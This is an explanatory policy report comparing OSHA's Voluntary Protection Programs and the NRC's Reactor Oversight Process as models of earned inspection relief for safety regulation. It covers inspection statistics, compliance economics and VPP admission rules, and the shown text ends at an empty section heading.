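# Earned regulatory relief for highly rated operators: OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, and frontier AI

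## How OSHA and the NRC tie inspection to performance

Earned relief is lighter inspection, or some other easing of regulation, that a safety regulator gives an operator because of its safety record or rating. Two US agencies have run such schemes for decades. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, takes worksites off its routine inspection lists once they qualify for its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, rates every operating power reactor under its Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) and inspects a reactor more when its rating falls. Legislators and researchers have since proposed similar schemes for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The record of the two older schemes provides some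 evidence of whether such schemes work.

### Millions of worksites, fewer than a hundred reactors

OSHA sets and enforces safety standards for almost every kind of private employer, from roofers to oil refiners. Many states run their own programmes, known as State Plans, which must be at least as effective as the federal one. These plans cover over 40 percent of US workers, according to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

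Even with the states' help, inspectors are scarce. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* counts about 1,850 federal and state inspectors for 130 million workers at more than 8 million worksites. Later counts are lower. Federal inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Labor Department Inspector General figures reposted in SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges*. In its 2026 report, the union federation AFL-CIO counted 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, according to Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows*. The workplace totals clearly come from different counts, but the AFL-CIO's figures work out to about 7,300 workplaces per inspector.

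Federal OSHA carried out 30,283 inspections in fiscal year 2025, roughly half of them in construction, and plans 20,855 in 2026 and 22,040 in 2027, according to its budget request. If a little under 60 percent of the 12 million workplaces fall to federal OSHA, in line with its share of the workforce, its inspectors would need about 300 years to visit each one once at the 2027 rate. OSHA therefore has to choose which sites to inspect, and each site it can safely skip frees an inspector to visit a more dangerous one.

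The NRC oversees few enough sites that it can station inspectors at all of them. UPI's *NRC proposes fewer inspections at U.S. nuclear plants* (2019) reported 97 functioning reactors at nearly 60 plants, and closures and two new units in Georgia have since left the total in the mid-nineties. Two resident inspectors typically work at each plant, according to Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (2026), and other inspectors visit through the year. They check that valves close, pumps work and electrical equipment can supply power in an emergency. They also check the plant's security, radiation protection and readiness for earthquakes and severe weather.

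The Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, for example, had two full-time resident inspectors and roughly 4,500 hours of NRC inspection activity in 2018, an NRC spokesman told The Calvert Recorder (*Fewer nuke plant inspections considered*). The NRC had scheduled nearly 30 more inspections there for 2019 and 2020.

### Four kinds of inspection

OSHA conducts both programmed and unprogrammed inspections. Programmed inspections are routine ones that OSHA schedules using its own selection criteria, which are based mostly on danger. It runs national and local emphasis programmes for particular hazards, and separate targeting schemes for individual sites and for construction. Unprogrammed inspections follow an event, such as a death, an amputation, a worker's complaint or a referral from another agency.

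The balance of OSHA's inspections has shifted from programmed toward unprogrammed. OSHA's *2019 enforcement summary* lists 18,493 unprogrammed inspections for fiscal 2019, of which 919 followed deaths or catastrophes, 7,391 followed complaints and 6,718 followed referrals. The 14,900 programmed inspections that year made up about 45 percent of the total. For 2027, OSHA expects only 20 to 30 percent of its planned inspections to be programmed, or 4,400 to 6,600.

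The VPP exemption covers only programmed inspections, so it spares a typical employer less as OSHA schedules fewer of them. It is probably still worth something to a firm in a high-hazard industry, where OSHA concentrates its remaining programmed inspections.

Every operating reactor receives the NRC's baseline inspection, whatever its rating. The NRC adds supplemental inspection when a reactor's performance falls. It also sends inspectors after particular events at a plant, much as OSHA does after an accident. The NRC's brochure *Reactor Oversight Process* (2016) defines the baseline as the minimum "required to ensure plant safety and security", which leaves no obvious room for inspecting a well-run plant less.

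### Subtracting from a routine, adding to a minimum

OSHA exempts qualifying sites from routine inspection, while the NRC requires a minimum level of inspection for every reactor and adds more where performance is poor. A top-rated reactor avoids the extra scrutiny that a worse-rated plant receives, but it is never exempt from the minimum.

| | Voluntary Protection Programs | Reactor Oversight Process |
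|---|---|---|
| Who is rated | Worksites and mobile workforces whose employers apply | Every operating commercial power reactor |
| Who gives the rating | OSHA; its head, the Assistant Secretary, decides on new participants | The NRC |
| Inputs | Injury and illness rates against the industry average; an on-site evaluation of the safety management system; a yearly self-evaluation | Inspection findings, and performance indicators that the plant owner reports each quarter |
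| What the top rating brings | Removal from programmed inspection lists | Baseline inspection with nothing added |
| What remains | Unprogrammed inspections; an on-site evaluation every three to five years | Baseline inspection, resident inspectors, and inspection after particular events |
| How the rating is lost | OSHA puts the site on conditional status or terminates its participation, or the site withdraws | An indicator or finding turns out worse than green, the best of four colours |

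The table makes VPP look more graduated than it is. OSHA has two main levels, Star for sites that meet every requirement and Merit for good sites that still have improvements to make, and it removes participants at both levels from its programmed inspection lists. But OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs*, an evaluation of injury rates for 2024, drew on 1,006 federal sites outside construction, of which 997 were Star and only two were Merit. In practice, a worksite is either in the program or not, while a reactor can be in any of five columns of the NRC's Action Matrix, each with its own set response.

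OSHA still inspects and evaluates VPP sites. In its fact sheet *Voluntary Protection Programs*, the agency commits to inspecting them after valid complaints, accidents, deaths, chemical leaks and other significant events. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) that the first evaluation visit usually took about four days and three to five OSHA staff. A Star site then gets another evaluation every three to five years, which is far more often than an ordinary workplace can expect an inspector. When OSHA designed a version of VPP for construction firms, it dropped a plan to visit more of each firm's projects. It explained in *Revisions to the Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) that this was partly because the plan would often have meant more visits than a firm outside VPP typically receives.

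An evaluation visit differs from an enforcement inspection. The employer requests it and knows it is coming, and the team judges whether the site deserves recognition. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) gives the site up to 90 days to correct compliance problems if it protects its workers in the meantime. The manual also lets OSHA take an applicant off the programmed inspection list up to 75 days before the first evaluation, so the relief can begin slightly before OSHA confirms that the site has earned it.

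The choice of starting point matters most when a rating is wrong. If OSHA admits a site that does not deserve it, the exemption removes one way OSHA might have found out. That leaves complaints, accidents, the site's own yearly reports and the next evaluation, which may be years away. If the NRC rates a reactor too highly, baseline inspection continues and may produce a finding that corrects the rating. One NRC employee told Nilsen, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." This safeguard requires a permanent inspection force at every site, good or bad, which OSHA could not fund for even a small fraction of the workplaces it covers.

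### Where the two schemes came from

The federal VPP followed an experiment that began in California in 1979. OSHA announced the national program in a Federal Register notice on 2 July 1982, relying on a passage of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 about "encouraging employers and employees in their efforts" to reduce hazards. The Act does not mention VPP or any exemption for good performers, so the program rests on OSHA's discretion. Its supporters have long wanted a firmer basis, and a bill before Congress in January 2026 would have made the program permanent.

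OSHA says it grants the exemption because it has too few inspectors. Its fact sheet describes VPP as a complement to enforcement that lets the agency concentrate on higher-risk establishments.

The scheme stayed small for a decade and then grew fast. OSHA's *Current VPP Statistics* (2019) lists 11 federal sites at the end of 1982, 104 in 1992, 665 in 2002 and a peak of 1,720 in 2010, followed by a decline to about 1,400. OSHA's *Current Federal and State-Plan Sites in the VPP* (2019) lists 2,130 sites in July 2019, of which 1,398 were federal and 732 were in state-run schemes. The total has probably shrunk since. A January 2026 column in BIC Magazine put it at "nearly 1,900", which would be about one in every 6,000 US workplaces. The column was written to promote the scheme, so the figure is unlikely to be an underestimate. OSHA approved only 26 new sites in fiscal 2025.

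Serious accidents are possible at some of these sites. Of the 1,006 federal sites in the 2024 evaluation, 277 came under OSHA's process safety management standard, which applies to employers that use or make more than set quantities of highly hazardous chemicals.

The ROP has a longer and more troubled history. Dave Lochbaum (2016), who followed reactor safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, recounts it with some sarcasm in *Reactor Oversight Process*. He writes that the NRC at first gave reactors letter grades twice a year, and that the lowest grade was a C, for acceptable performance. Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, had been getting Bs.

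The NRC replaced the letters with the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), which scored plants from 1 to 3 about once every two years. Even a 3, the worst score, meant "acceptable". Plants with poor scores could be put on a Watch List, but SALP gave the NRC little it could do about them beyond monitoring. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of SALP's last ten years on the list. During the SALP period, more than three dozen reactors had to stay shut for over a year while their owners dealt with accumulated safety problems. In March 1996 *Time* magazine put the Millstone plant's troubles on its cover, and by Lochbaum's account that ended SALP.

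The NRC's own criticism of SALP is similar but milder. An NRC commissioner wrote in a 2026 vote sheet that the agency had adopted the ROP because of concerns that SALP was inconsistent, too subjective and not focused enough on the most important safety issues. After dropping one intermediate design, the staff held a four-day workshop in 1998 with inspectors, industry, states and public interest groups, tried the new process at six reactors, and extended it nationwide in April 2000.

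Two of the changes matter directly for earned relief. The NRC now rates each reactor every quarter, so a decline shows sooner. It has also set in advance the response to each level of performance, whereas a bad score under SALP required little action. Although Lochbaum was not a natural ally of the agency, he called the ROP the second best thing the NRC had done in four decades.

### The NRC lowers its minimum

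The baseline is a minimum that the NRC can change, though it changed little in 25 years. The ROP began with a baseline of about 2,165 inspection hours per reactor site a year. A staff paper quoted in another NRC vote sheet put the figure at 2,012 hours in 2025. In 2019 the staff proposed, among other cuts, reducing inspections of how plants find and fix their own problems from every two years to every three. House Democrats objected that this would weaken vital oversight.

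The larger change came on 25 March 2026, when the Commission voted to cut back the programme. Baseline hours fall by 38 percent when the vote is combined with savings from 2025 and others the agency had proposed for security inspections, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. If that percentage applies to the 2,012 hours, about 1,250 remain. Before the vote, officials told Nilsen that the cuts would not affect the resident inspectors.

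The NRC gave several reasons for the changes, including a 2024 statute and an executive order that both pushed it towards efficiency. It also cited the industry's record, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC press release that the changes reflected "the high levels of industry safety performance". This is a form of earned relief, but the whole fleet receives it for its collective record. A reactor whose performance has just declined gets the same reduced baseline inspection as the best performers, and the NRC relies on supplemental inspection to make up the difference.

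That reliance assumes that the reduced baseline inspections will still catch a decline in performance. Performance indicators will reveal some declines without an inspector, but detecting the rest depends on inspection findings, and inspectors with fewer hours have fewer chances to make them. In the same decision, recorded in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the Commission revised the test inspectors use to decide whether an issue is more than minor. An issue that fails the test does not count towards a reactor's rating. Speaking to Nilsen, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane drew a comparison with Japan before the Fukushima meltdown, where "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems. The comparison is a stretch because the NRC still keeps inspectors at every plant, but the cut in hours moves the agency somewhat closer to OSHA, which treats a good record as a reason to inspect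 less.

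## Deciding whether a good record should earn fewer inspections

There are three main arguments for inspecting operators with good records less often. Skipping a safe site frees an inspector to visit a dangerous one. An exemption that the regulator can take away gives the operator something to lose. And a regulator that shows some trust may get more cooperation in return. The main argument against relief is that inspections prevent injuries, so each skipped inspection raises the risk of injury.

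### Harrington's two groups

By the 1980s, economists had noticed that firms mostly obeyed environmental rules even though agencies inspected them rarely and fined them lightly. In the standard theory, a firm complies when compliance costs less than the expected penalty, which is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine. If that theory were right, many of these firms would have broken the rules.

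The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988, which *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) restates and tests. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It inspects firms in the good group rarely and fines them lightly, and it inspects firms in the bad group often and fines them heavily. A firm caught violating in the good group moves to the bad group, and a firm found complying in the bad group has some chance of moving back.

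In this model, firms with very low compliance costs always comply and firms with very high costs never do. Firms with costs in between comply when they are in the bad group but violate when they are in the good group, which the regulator trusts.

Cason and Gangadharan's numbers show how this happens. In the good group, a firm has a 20 percent chance of inspection each period and the fine is 50, so the average fine for violating is 10. In the bad group, the chance is 50 percent and the fine is 300, so the average is 150. Suppose compliance costs a firm 200 per period. If it could never leave the bad group, it would violate, because 150 is less than 200. But if a clean inspection gives it a 90 percent chance of returning to the good group, it is better off complying until it gets out. Economists call this extra incentive "leverage".

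Once back in the good group, the firm violates until an inspector catches it again. In the long run it spends about 69 percent of its time violating in the good group and 31 percent complying in the bad one. The regulator inspects it in about 29 percent of periods and gets this much compliance from a firm that would otherwise never comply. That might be a decent result for minor pollution but would be terrible for a reactor.

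Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, explains why the threat of being moved to the bad group doesn't make firms in the good group comply. A firm that always complies pays the same compliance cost in either group, so it loses nothing by moving. Only the expected fine in the good group, 10 in the example, gives it a reason to comply there. Friesen concludes that dividing firms into groups has no advantage for an agency that wants full compliance, because the agency would have to inspect the good group as often as it would inspect all firms if it didn't divide them.

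Friesen also worked out the cheapest two-group scheme for an agency that will settle for partial compliance. The agency never inspects the good group, so firms in it always violate. It moves firms into the bad group at random, and they get out only by passing an inspection. The scheme is feasible only when the agency's compliance target is modest and compliance costs little relative to the largest fine. But it shows that a regulator can save inspections while failing badly to get well-rated firms to comply.

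Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, who each made 61 choices to comply or violate for small cash payments. Where the model predicted that students in the good group would always violate, they did so 73 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the treatment. In the bad group, with a compliance cost of 200, students violated 37 percent of the time when a clean inspection was likely to return them to the good group and 49 percent when it was not. The model predicted zero and 100 percent. The prospect of regaining good status therefore reduced violations, but by much less than predicted. Cason and Gangadharan attributed the gap to ordinary mistakes, which students made more often when they cost little.

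Students playing for about $13 are a poor stand-in for chemical companies. Field studies have a different weakness, because researchers rarely know what uninspected firms were doing. Cason and Gangadharan cite two field studies that fit Harrington's model. Helland found in 1998 that US pulp and paper firms caught in violation were inspected more often for the next one or two quarters. Eckert found in 2004 that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, though only slightly.

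High compliance despite low fines is not good evidence that firms fear losing a favourable status, because it has other explanations. In the model in *Regulatory Dealing*, for example, an agency tolerates violations in some places to get more compliance in others.

### When the status itself has value

Harrington's result depends on the assumption that a compliant firm gains nothing from being in the good group. In real schemes, such a firm may value avoiding the disruption of inspections, or having a public mark of quality to show customers and recruits. It then has something to lose by violating, and a simple condition describes when that loss is enough to deter it.

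Let *c* be the operator's cost of complying and *p* the chance that the regulator detects a violation. Let *F* be the fine, *S* the value of the status to the operator, and *q* the chance that detection costs the operator its status. The operator complies when

*c* < *p*(*F* + *qS*).

The table applies the condition to an operator with a compliance cost of 10 facing a fine of 20. The numbers are invented.

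| Situation | *p* | *S* | *q* | *p*(*F* + *qS*) | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No status at stake | 0.25 | 0 | – | 5 | Violates |
| Regulator always withdraws status after detection | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 12 | Complies |
| Regulator withdraws status one time in five | 0.1 | 100 | 0.2 | 4 | Violates |
| Regulator always withdraws status but detects half as much | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 6 | Violates |
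| Regulator withdraws status so late that the operator loses only 60 of the 100 | 0.1 | 60 | 1 | 8 | Violates |

The first two rows are the best case for earned relief. The regulator cuts its detection rate by more than half, and an operator that used to violate now complies. But the result is fragile. At a detection rate of 0.1, the operator complies only if it expects to lose its status more than 80 percent of the time when the regulator catches it violating. Even if withdrawal is certain, the detection rate must be at least about 0.083 for the operator to comply. Relief is a bad policy if the regulator detects too few violations, or if it withdraws status too rarely or too slowly.

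An exemption from inspection makes the first of these problems worse, because the reward is a lower *p*, and the threat of losing the reward depends on *p*. Under a full exemption, the regulator inspects only after an accident or a complaint. VPP sites also get evaluation visits, but they know when those are coming. Some violations lead to no accident or complaint for years. A worn pressure valve may injure nobody until it fails, and workers can complain only about hazards they recognise. Withdrawal isn't certain either, since OSHA has let some sites keep their VPP status after a worker's death.

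A regulator could reward a good operator without reducing detection by offering public recognition or faster paperwork while still inspecting it unannounced. OSHA schedules so few programmed inspections that recognition may already be most of what a typical VPP site gets from its status. If so, OSHA could drop the exemption from those inspections and keep most of the incentive.

A regulator could also set larger penalties for operators that accept lighter inspection. *Punishment Menus* (Alfago, Klick and Mungan, 2026) models a regulator that lets people choose in advance between a low chance of an audit with a high penalty and a high chance with a low penalty. People who are unlikely to break the rules choose fewer audits and higher penalties. In the model, offering this choice requires fewer audits and deters more violations than a single scheme would. The choice also helps when the regulator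 doesn't know which operators are good, which is a problem for any rating scheme.

In the invented example, a fine of 120 would have the same effect as a fine of 20 plus the certain loss of a status worth 100. The law may not allow a fine that large. Cason and Gangadharan note that many US states cap environmental penalties, for example at $5,000 a day. A valuable status is most useful to a regulator where the law limits fines. A larger penalty also can't make up for a very low chance of detection. If that chance falls to 1 percent, the total penalty has to exceed 1,000, a hundred times the cost of complying.

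### Cooperation and monitoring

Firms obey the law for reasons besides money. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that a regulator should try persuasion first, punish a firm that cheats, and forgive it when it reforms. They call this tit-for-tat, after the game theory strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. They describe the regulator's options as a pyramid, with frequent persuasion at the bottom and rare, severe sanctions, such as revoking a licence, at the top. The regulator moves up or down the pyramid as the firm's performance changes, and moving down is their nearest equivalent to earned relief.

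They argue that a mine inspectorate that prosecutes every violation will spend more time in court than in mines. They also worry that punishment insults managers who think of themselves as responsible, and that these managers then stop trying. Braithwaite, who had spent years watching inspectors in nursing homes, reports that managers often agreed to expensive improvements even where the regulator never took legal action. When he asked why, they gave answers such as "because it is the law".

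Persuasion still needs a threat of punishment behind it. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These percentages are one official's impressions of wartime price controls, so they should not be taken too seriously. But if they are even roughly right, a regulator that stops catching the 5 percent who cheat also risks losing the compliance of the 75 percent.

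Ayres and Braithwaite admit that persuasion fails when a profit-seeking firm will meet the regulator only once. They take their game theory from John Scholz, whose *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* lists a related condition, that firms must care enough about future encounters to give up short-term gains from evasion. Refinery and reactor operators probably meet this condition because they deal with the same regulator for decades, but a construction contractor that moves from state to state may not.

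*Responsive Regulation* argues mostly for a gentler response to what inspectors find, not for fewer inspections. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to spend less on litigation so they can spend more on monitoring and persuasion. Tit-for-tat also depends on retaliating soon after a firm cheats, which a regulator can't do if it doesn't notice the cheating. The NRC inspects every plant at a minimum level and responds more strongly as performance falls, which fits the theory better than OSHA's exemption does.

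Braithwaite has since become more sceptical of rewards. *Rewards and Regulation* (Braithwaite, 2002) argues that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation, partly because firms tend to game a regulator's rewards. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesises that tit-for-tat works only where the regulator has built up the capacity to bring the law into line with what people think is right. A regulator that rarely visits would presumably find this harder.

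### What a skipped inspection costs

The best evidence on what inspections achieve comes from agencies that inspected some sites at random, which avoids two problems with other inspection data. Most OSHA inspections follow accidents or complaints, so inspected sites tend to be more dangerous to begin with, and injuries often fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 uninspected workplaces, each matched by industry and region and as closely as possible by size. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees. Levine (2012) described the work a month later, in testimony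 of the same title to a House hearing on VPP.

The team counted workers' compensation claims rather than injuries in the logs that employers keep for OSHA. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so an inspection can appear to increase injuries when it has only increased how many get recorded.

Inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26 percent lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. Inspections did not appear to harm the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 percent of inspected firms had closed, against 5.6 percent of the others. The estimated average effect on sales was close to zero but less precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent, so the study cannot rule out a substantial loss.

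This study falls slightly short of the randomised evaluation that Levine called the "gold standard". Department of Labor reviewers point out that the researchers never had the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group from firms that had not been inspected. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited, so the comparison group may include firms they chose to skip. The reviewers rated the causal evidence as moderate, but accepted that the two groups had similar injury levels and trends beforehand, which makes it likely that inspections caused at least part of the drop.

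Levine estimated that each inspection saved society about $230,000 over five years in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings. This figure is much less certain than the injury result because it applies the 26 percent fall in compensation costs to a national estimate of the total cost of injuries. If the 9.4 percent fall in the number of injuries is the better guide, the saving is closer to $85,000.

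Earlier research was mixed. Levine lists several studies from 1979 to 1991 that found no link between inspections and injuries, although most of the more recent ones did find one. The same team later studied a federal OSHA programme that targeted dangerous workplaces and assigned some inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. This is close to the team's earlier estimate, which counted all injury claims rather than only serious injuries.

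Both studies probably leave out some of the benefit of inspections. Levine notes that the Californian study could not measure how the threat of an inspection affects firms that don't receive one. An exemption removes that threat as well as the visit. Any caution that remains from past inspections may also wear off. A white paper from the EPA, the US environmental regulator, includes the finding that the deterrent effect of a regulator's reputation tends to decay, but lists it as suggested but unproven.

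We can't learn much about rare disasters from either study. The Californian firms had 34 employees on average, and the injuries were mostly the kind that happen every year. If one inspection every few decades prevents a refinery explosion, the effect would hardly show up in data like these, but that inspection could be worth more than all the others.

### Whether inspectors go somewhere worse

A regulator gives up less by skipping a good site than a bad one, provided that the site really is good. The federal figures imply that a typical workplace in the programme would have had about 27 serious injuries over five years without an inspection. Suppose that a well-run site would have nine, and that an inspection would prevent 9 percent of them, as it does at the typical workplace. That second assumption goes beyond the studies, which covered dangerous workplaces. An inspection would then prevent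 about 0.8 injuries at the well-run site and 2.4 at the typical one. Moving an inspection from the well-run site to the typical one would therefore prevent 1.6 more injuries overall, while dropping it altogether would lead to 0.8 more injuries.

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict the effects of inspections. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they urged OSHA to adopt this kind of targeting.

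Their result supports sending inspectors where OSHA expects the most injuries, but it does not justify exempting every site with a low recorded rate. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many fully compliant firms and misses dangerous ones whose rates are low because they report inaccurately or because their hazards have not yet hurt anyone. Inaccurate reporting can be a large problem. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few of the biggest factories millions of dollars for keeping poor injury records, and according to Levine the rates such factories reported then more than doubled. Rewarding low rates gives firms another reason to under-report.

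VPP also probably doesn't free many inspectors. At the rate OSHA plans for 2027, the average workplace under federal jurisdiction has less than a one in a thousand chance of a programmed inspection in a year. Suppose a VPP site would otherwise face a 5 percent chance each year, more than fifty times the average, because its industry is dangerous. Five years of exemption would then save a quarter of an inspection on average. By the GAO's figures, the first evaluation visit takes 12 to 20 staff-days. An ordinary inspection would have to take at least 48 staff-days for the exemption to save as much time as that visit takes. Unless people from outside the inspectorate do most of the evaluating, VPP probably uses more of OSHA's time than it saves.

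The NRC can save far more time at each site. Its 2026 cut to baseline inspection frees perhaps 760 hours per site a year, but those hours help the worst performers only if the NRC uses them for supplemental inspection. The agency's emphasis on efficiency suggests that it may not put many of them back into inspection.

With OSHA's inspectorate shrinking as well, an inspector who skips a good site may simply be covering for a colleague who has left.

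## Admitting worksites to OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

The case for exempting good sites depends on how well OSHA picks them. Its current admission rules are in a manual, directive CSP 03-01-005, that took effect on 16 June 2026 and replaced an earlier edition with the same number (OSHA, 2020). OSHA lists the main changes as a longer set of required safety practices and two new honours for long-standing participants. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2026) ranked the revision among the most significant in recent years.

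### Who can apply

An employer can apply for a single fixed worksite, such as a factory or refinery, or for a long construction project. A contractor whose crews move between projects can apply for all its work within a defined area. Federal agencies can apply too. A further route for whole corporations is on hold while OSHA revises it.

OSHA rejects a site that has an open investigation or a contested citation, or that is on its list of severe violators. It also rejects a site that has had a willful violation or a work-related employee death in the past five years. If the person who died worked for a contractor, the bar lasts one year. OSHA can also count a company's other worksites against the applicant site if a company-wide policy at those worksites falls short of the Star standard.

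Most workplaces would pass the tests based on citations because no inspector has visited them in the past five years. Passing the test based on deaths is better evidence of safety, since employers must report a death within eight hours even if no inspector ever visits. But deaths are rare enough that a dangerous site can easily go five years without one.

Workers must support the application. At a unionised fixed site, every union must either sign it or state in writing that it supports VPP or doesn't oppose it. A union can withdraw its support at any time, and OSHA then asks the site to leave. Unions therefore have a veto, but workers without a union have a weaker check because OSHA judges their support mainly by interviewing some of them during its visit.

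### Seven elements instead of four

An applicant must have a safety management system, meaning the routines by which a site finds hazards, fixes them and checks its own work. OSHA used to divide this system into four elements. It now requires seven, which it took from guidance it published in 2016:

- **Management leadership.** Managers provide money and staff for safety, and face the same discipline as other workers when they break the rules.
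- **Worker participation.** Workers help to plan and run the system.
- **Hazard identification and assessment.** The site looks for hazards systematically.
- **Hazard prevention and control.** The site removes hazards or protects people from them, and practises its emergency procedures at least once a year.
- **Education and training.** Workers get training in a language they understand and during paid time.
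- **Program evaluation and improvement.** The site reviews the whole system every year and sends OSHA a written report.
- **Communication and coordination with contractors and staffing agencies.** Contractors' workers get the same protection as the site's own, and the site can remove a contractor that breaks its rules.

To earn Star status, a site must have had all of this working for at least a year. It can enter at Merit level when the basic elements are only ready to start.

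In the yearly report, participants must cover injuries and also document improvement in at least four of the eight "leading indicators" OSHA lists, which are meant to show trouble before anyone gets hurt. They include how quickly managers respond to hazard reports and how many workers have finished their training. Some are hard to interpret. For example, a rise in reported near misses might mean that workers have become more willing to speak up, or that the site has become more dangerous.

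The association that represents VPP participants welcomed the seven elements, according to Occupational Health & Safety, so its members probably do not expect much trouble meeting them.

### The injury rate test

The applicant must also have fewer injuries than is normal for its industry. OSHA calculates two rates from the site's injury log for the last three full calendar years. The total case rate counts every injury and illness that the employer has to record. The second rate counts only cases that led to days off work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. Both use the same formula:

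rate = cases × 200,000 / hours worked.

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the result is roughly the number of cases per 100 full-time workers.

For example, a site with about 250 workers that recorded 15 cases in 1.5 million hours over three years would have a total case rate of 15 × 200,000 / 1,500,000, or 2.0. If eight of those cases kept someone from their normal work, the rate for such cases would be 1.1.

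Both rates must be below the national averages that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for the industry. The site may choose any of the last three published years for the comparison, but must use the same year for both rates. Suppose that the industry's total case rate fell from 2.4 to 2.1 to 1.9 over those years, and its second rate from 1.3 to 1.2 to 1.0. A site whose rates fall between the averages for the last two years is worse than its industry in the latest year, but passes by choosing either of the earlier two. In an industry that is getting safer, some sites can therefore qualify with rates slightly worse than the current average.

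More seriously, the test is very noisy for small sites. A site with 50 workers logs about 100,000 hours a year, so one case gives it a rate of 2.0 for that year and two cases give 4.0. Averaging over three years helps, but a single case still moves the three-year rate by about 0.7. Many VPP sites are small. The GAO's 2009 review found that the share with 100 workers or fewer rose from 28 percent in 2003 to 39 percent in 2008.

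OSHA has an alternative calculation that lets small sites use the best three of their last four years. A site qualifies if two cases in the latest year would have given it a rate at least as high as the industry average in any of the last three published years. The 50-worker site qualifies easily, since two cases would give it a rate of 4.0.

The table estimates how often different sites would pass the total case test if the industry average were 2.4. It assumes that injuries happen at random at a steady underlying rate and that each site records all of them.

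| Underlying injury risk | 250 workers | 50 workers | 50 workers, best three of four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the industry average | over 99% | 89% | 98% |
| Equal to the average | 47% | 52% | 78% |
| One and a half times the average | 3% | 21% | 43% |

The standard test would wrongly reject about one in nine good small sites, and the alternative nearly eliminates that error. But the alternative also raises the chance of admitting a small site that is 50 percent more dangerous than average from 21 to 43 percent. Both true chances would be somewhat lower because the site has to pass on the second rate as well. If OSHA counted more years without dropping the worst one, it could reduce both kinds of error, though it would be relying on older data.

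A low injury rate is weak evidence that a small site is safe, even when the site's log is accurate, and false or suppressed reports would make it weaker. OSHA therefore has to learn most of what it needs to know from site visits.

### What happens during the evaluation

Applicants may wait a long time for that visit. A regional office sends back any application it hasn't reviewed within nine months. Once the office accepts an application, it should visit within six months according to one chapter of the manual and nine months according to another.

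The team has at least two members, who between them must cover safety engineering and industrial hygiene, which deals with exposure to hazards such as noise and chemicals. Sites with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals also need an auditor with chemical industry experience, who follows at least one complete process through the plant.

The team reads the site's records, walks through the workplace and interviews people in private. It recalculates the injury rates and checks first-aid reports for cases the site has misclassified. The team chooses whom to interview, which makes it harder for managers to select only contented employees.

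OSHA expects the site to correct hazards before the team leaves, if possible. Otherwise the usual 90-day limit applies, and OSHA won't finish the approval until the site has corrected them. If managers refuse to fix something dangerous, the team refers the matter to the head of OSHA, who can order enforcement. Unless that happens, inspectors can't base enforcement on what the team saw.

This arrangement gives an employer a good reason to be open with the team, and it probably gets some hazards fixed sooner than a citation and a legal contest would. The drawback is that the hazards the team finds count little against the applicant. Once the site has corrected them, the team leader removes the notes about them from the evaluation report. That report goes into a public file if OSHA approves the site, so the file may not show that the team found anything wrong. If an applicant withdraws, OSHA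 returns or deletes its application. Outsiders therefore can't use these files to work out how many applicants fail, or why.

OSHA allows more time for faults in pressure relief systems, the valves and pipes that stop a vessel from bursting. When a team finds such faults at a site already in VPP, the site has 90 days to correct them or to begin an engineering study and set up interim protection. If the workers have a union, the union must agree to that protection in writing. The site then spends a year on conditional status while it completes the study and draws up a repair plan. It normally has two years to finish the repairs, but OSHA sometimes allows four.

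OSHA's reason is that this work is complex and usually takes more than 90 days. That is fair, but the site can stay exempt from routine inspection throughout the work, while equipment meant to prevent an explosion has a known fault.

### The decision and the relief

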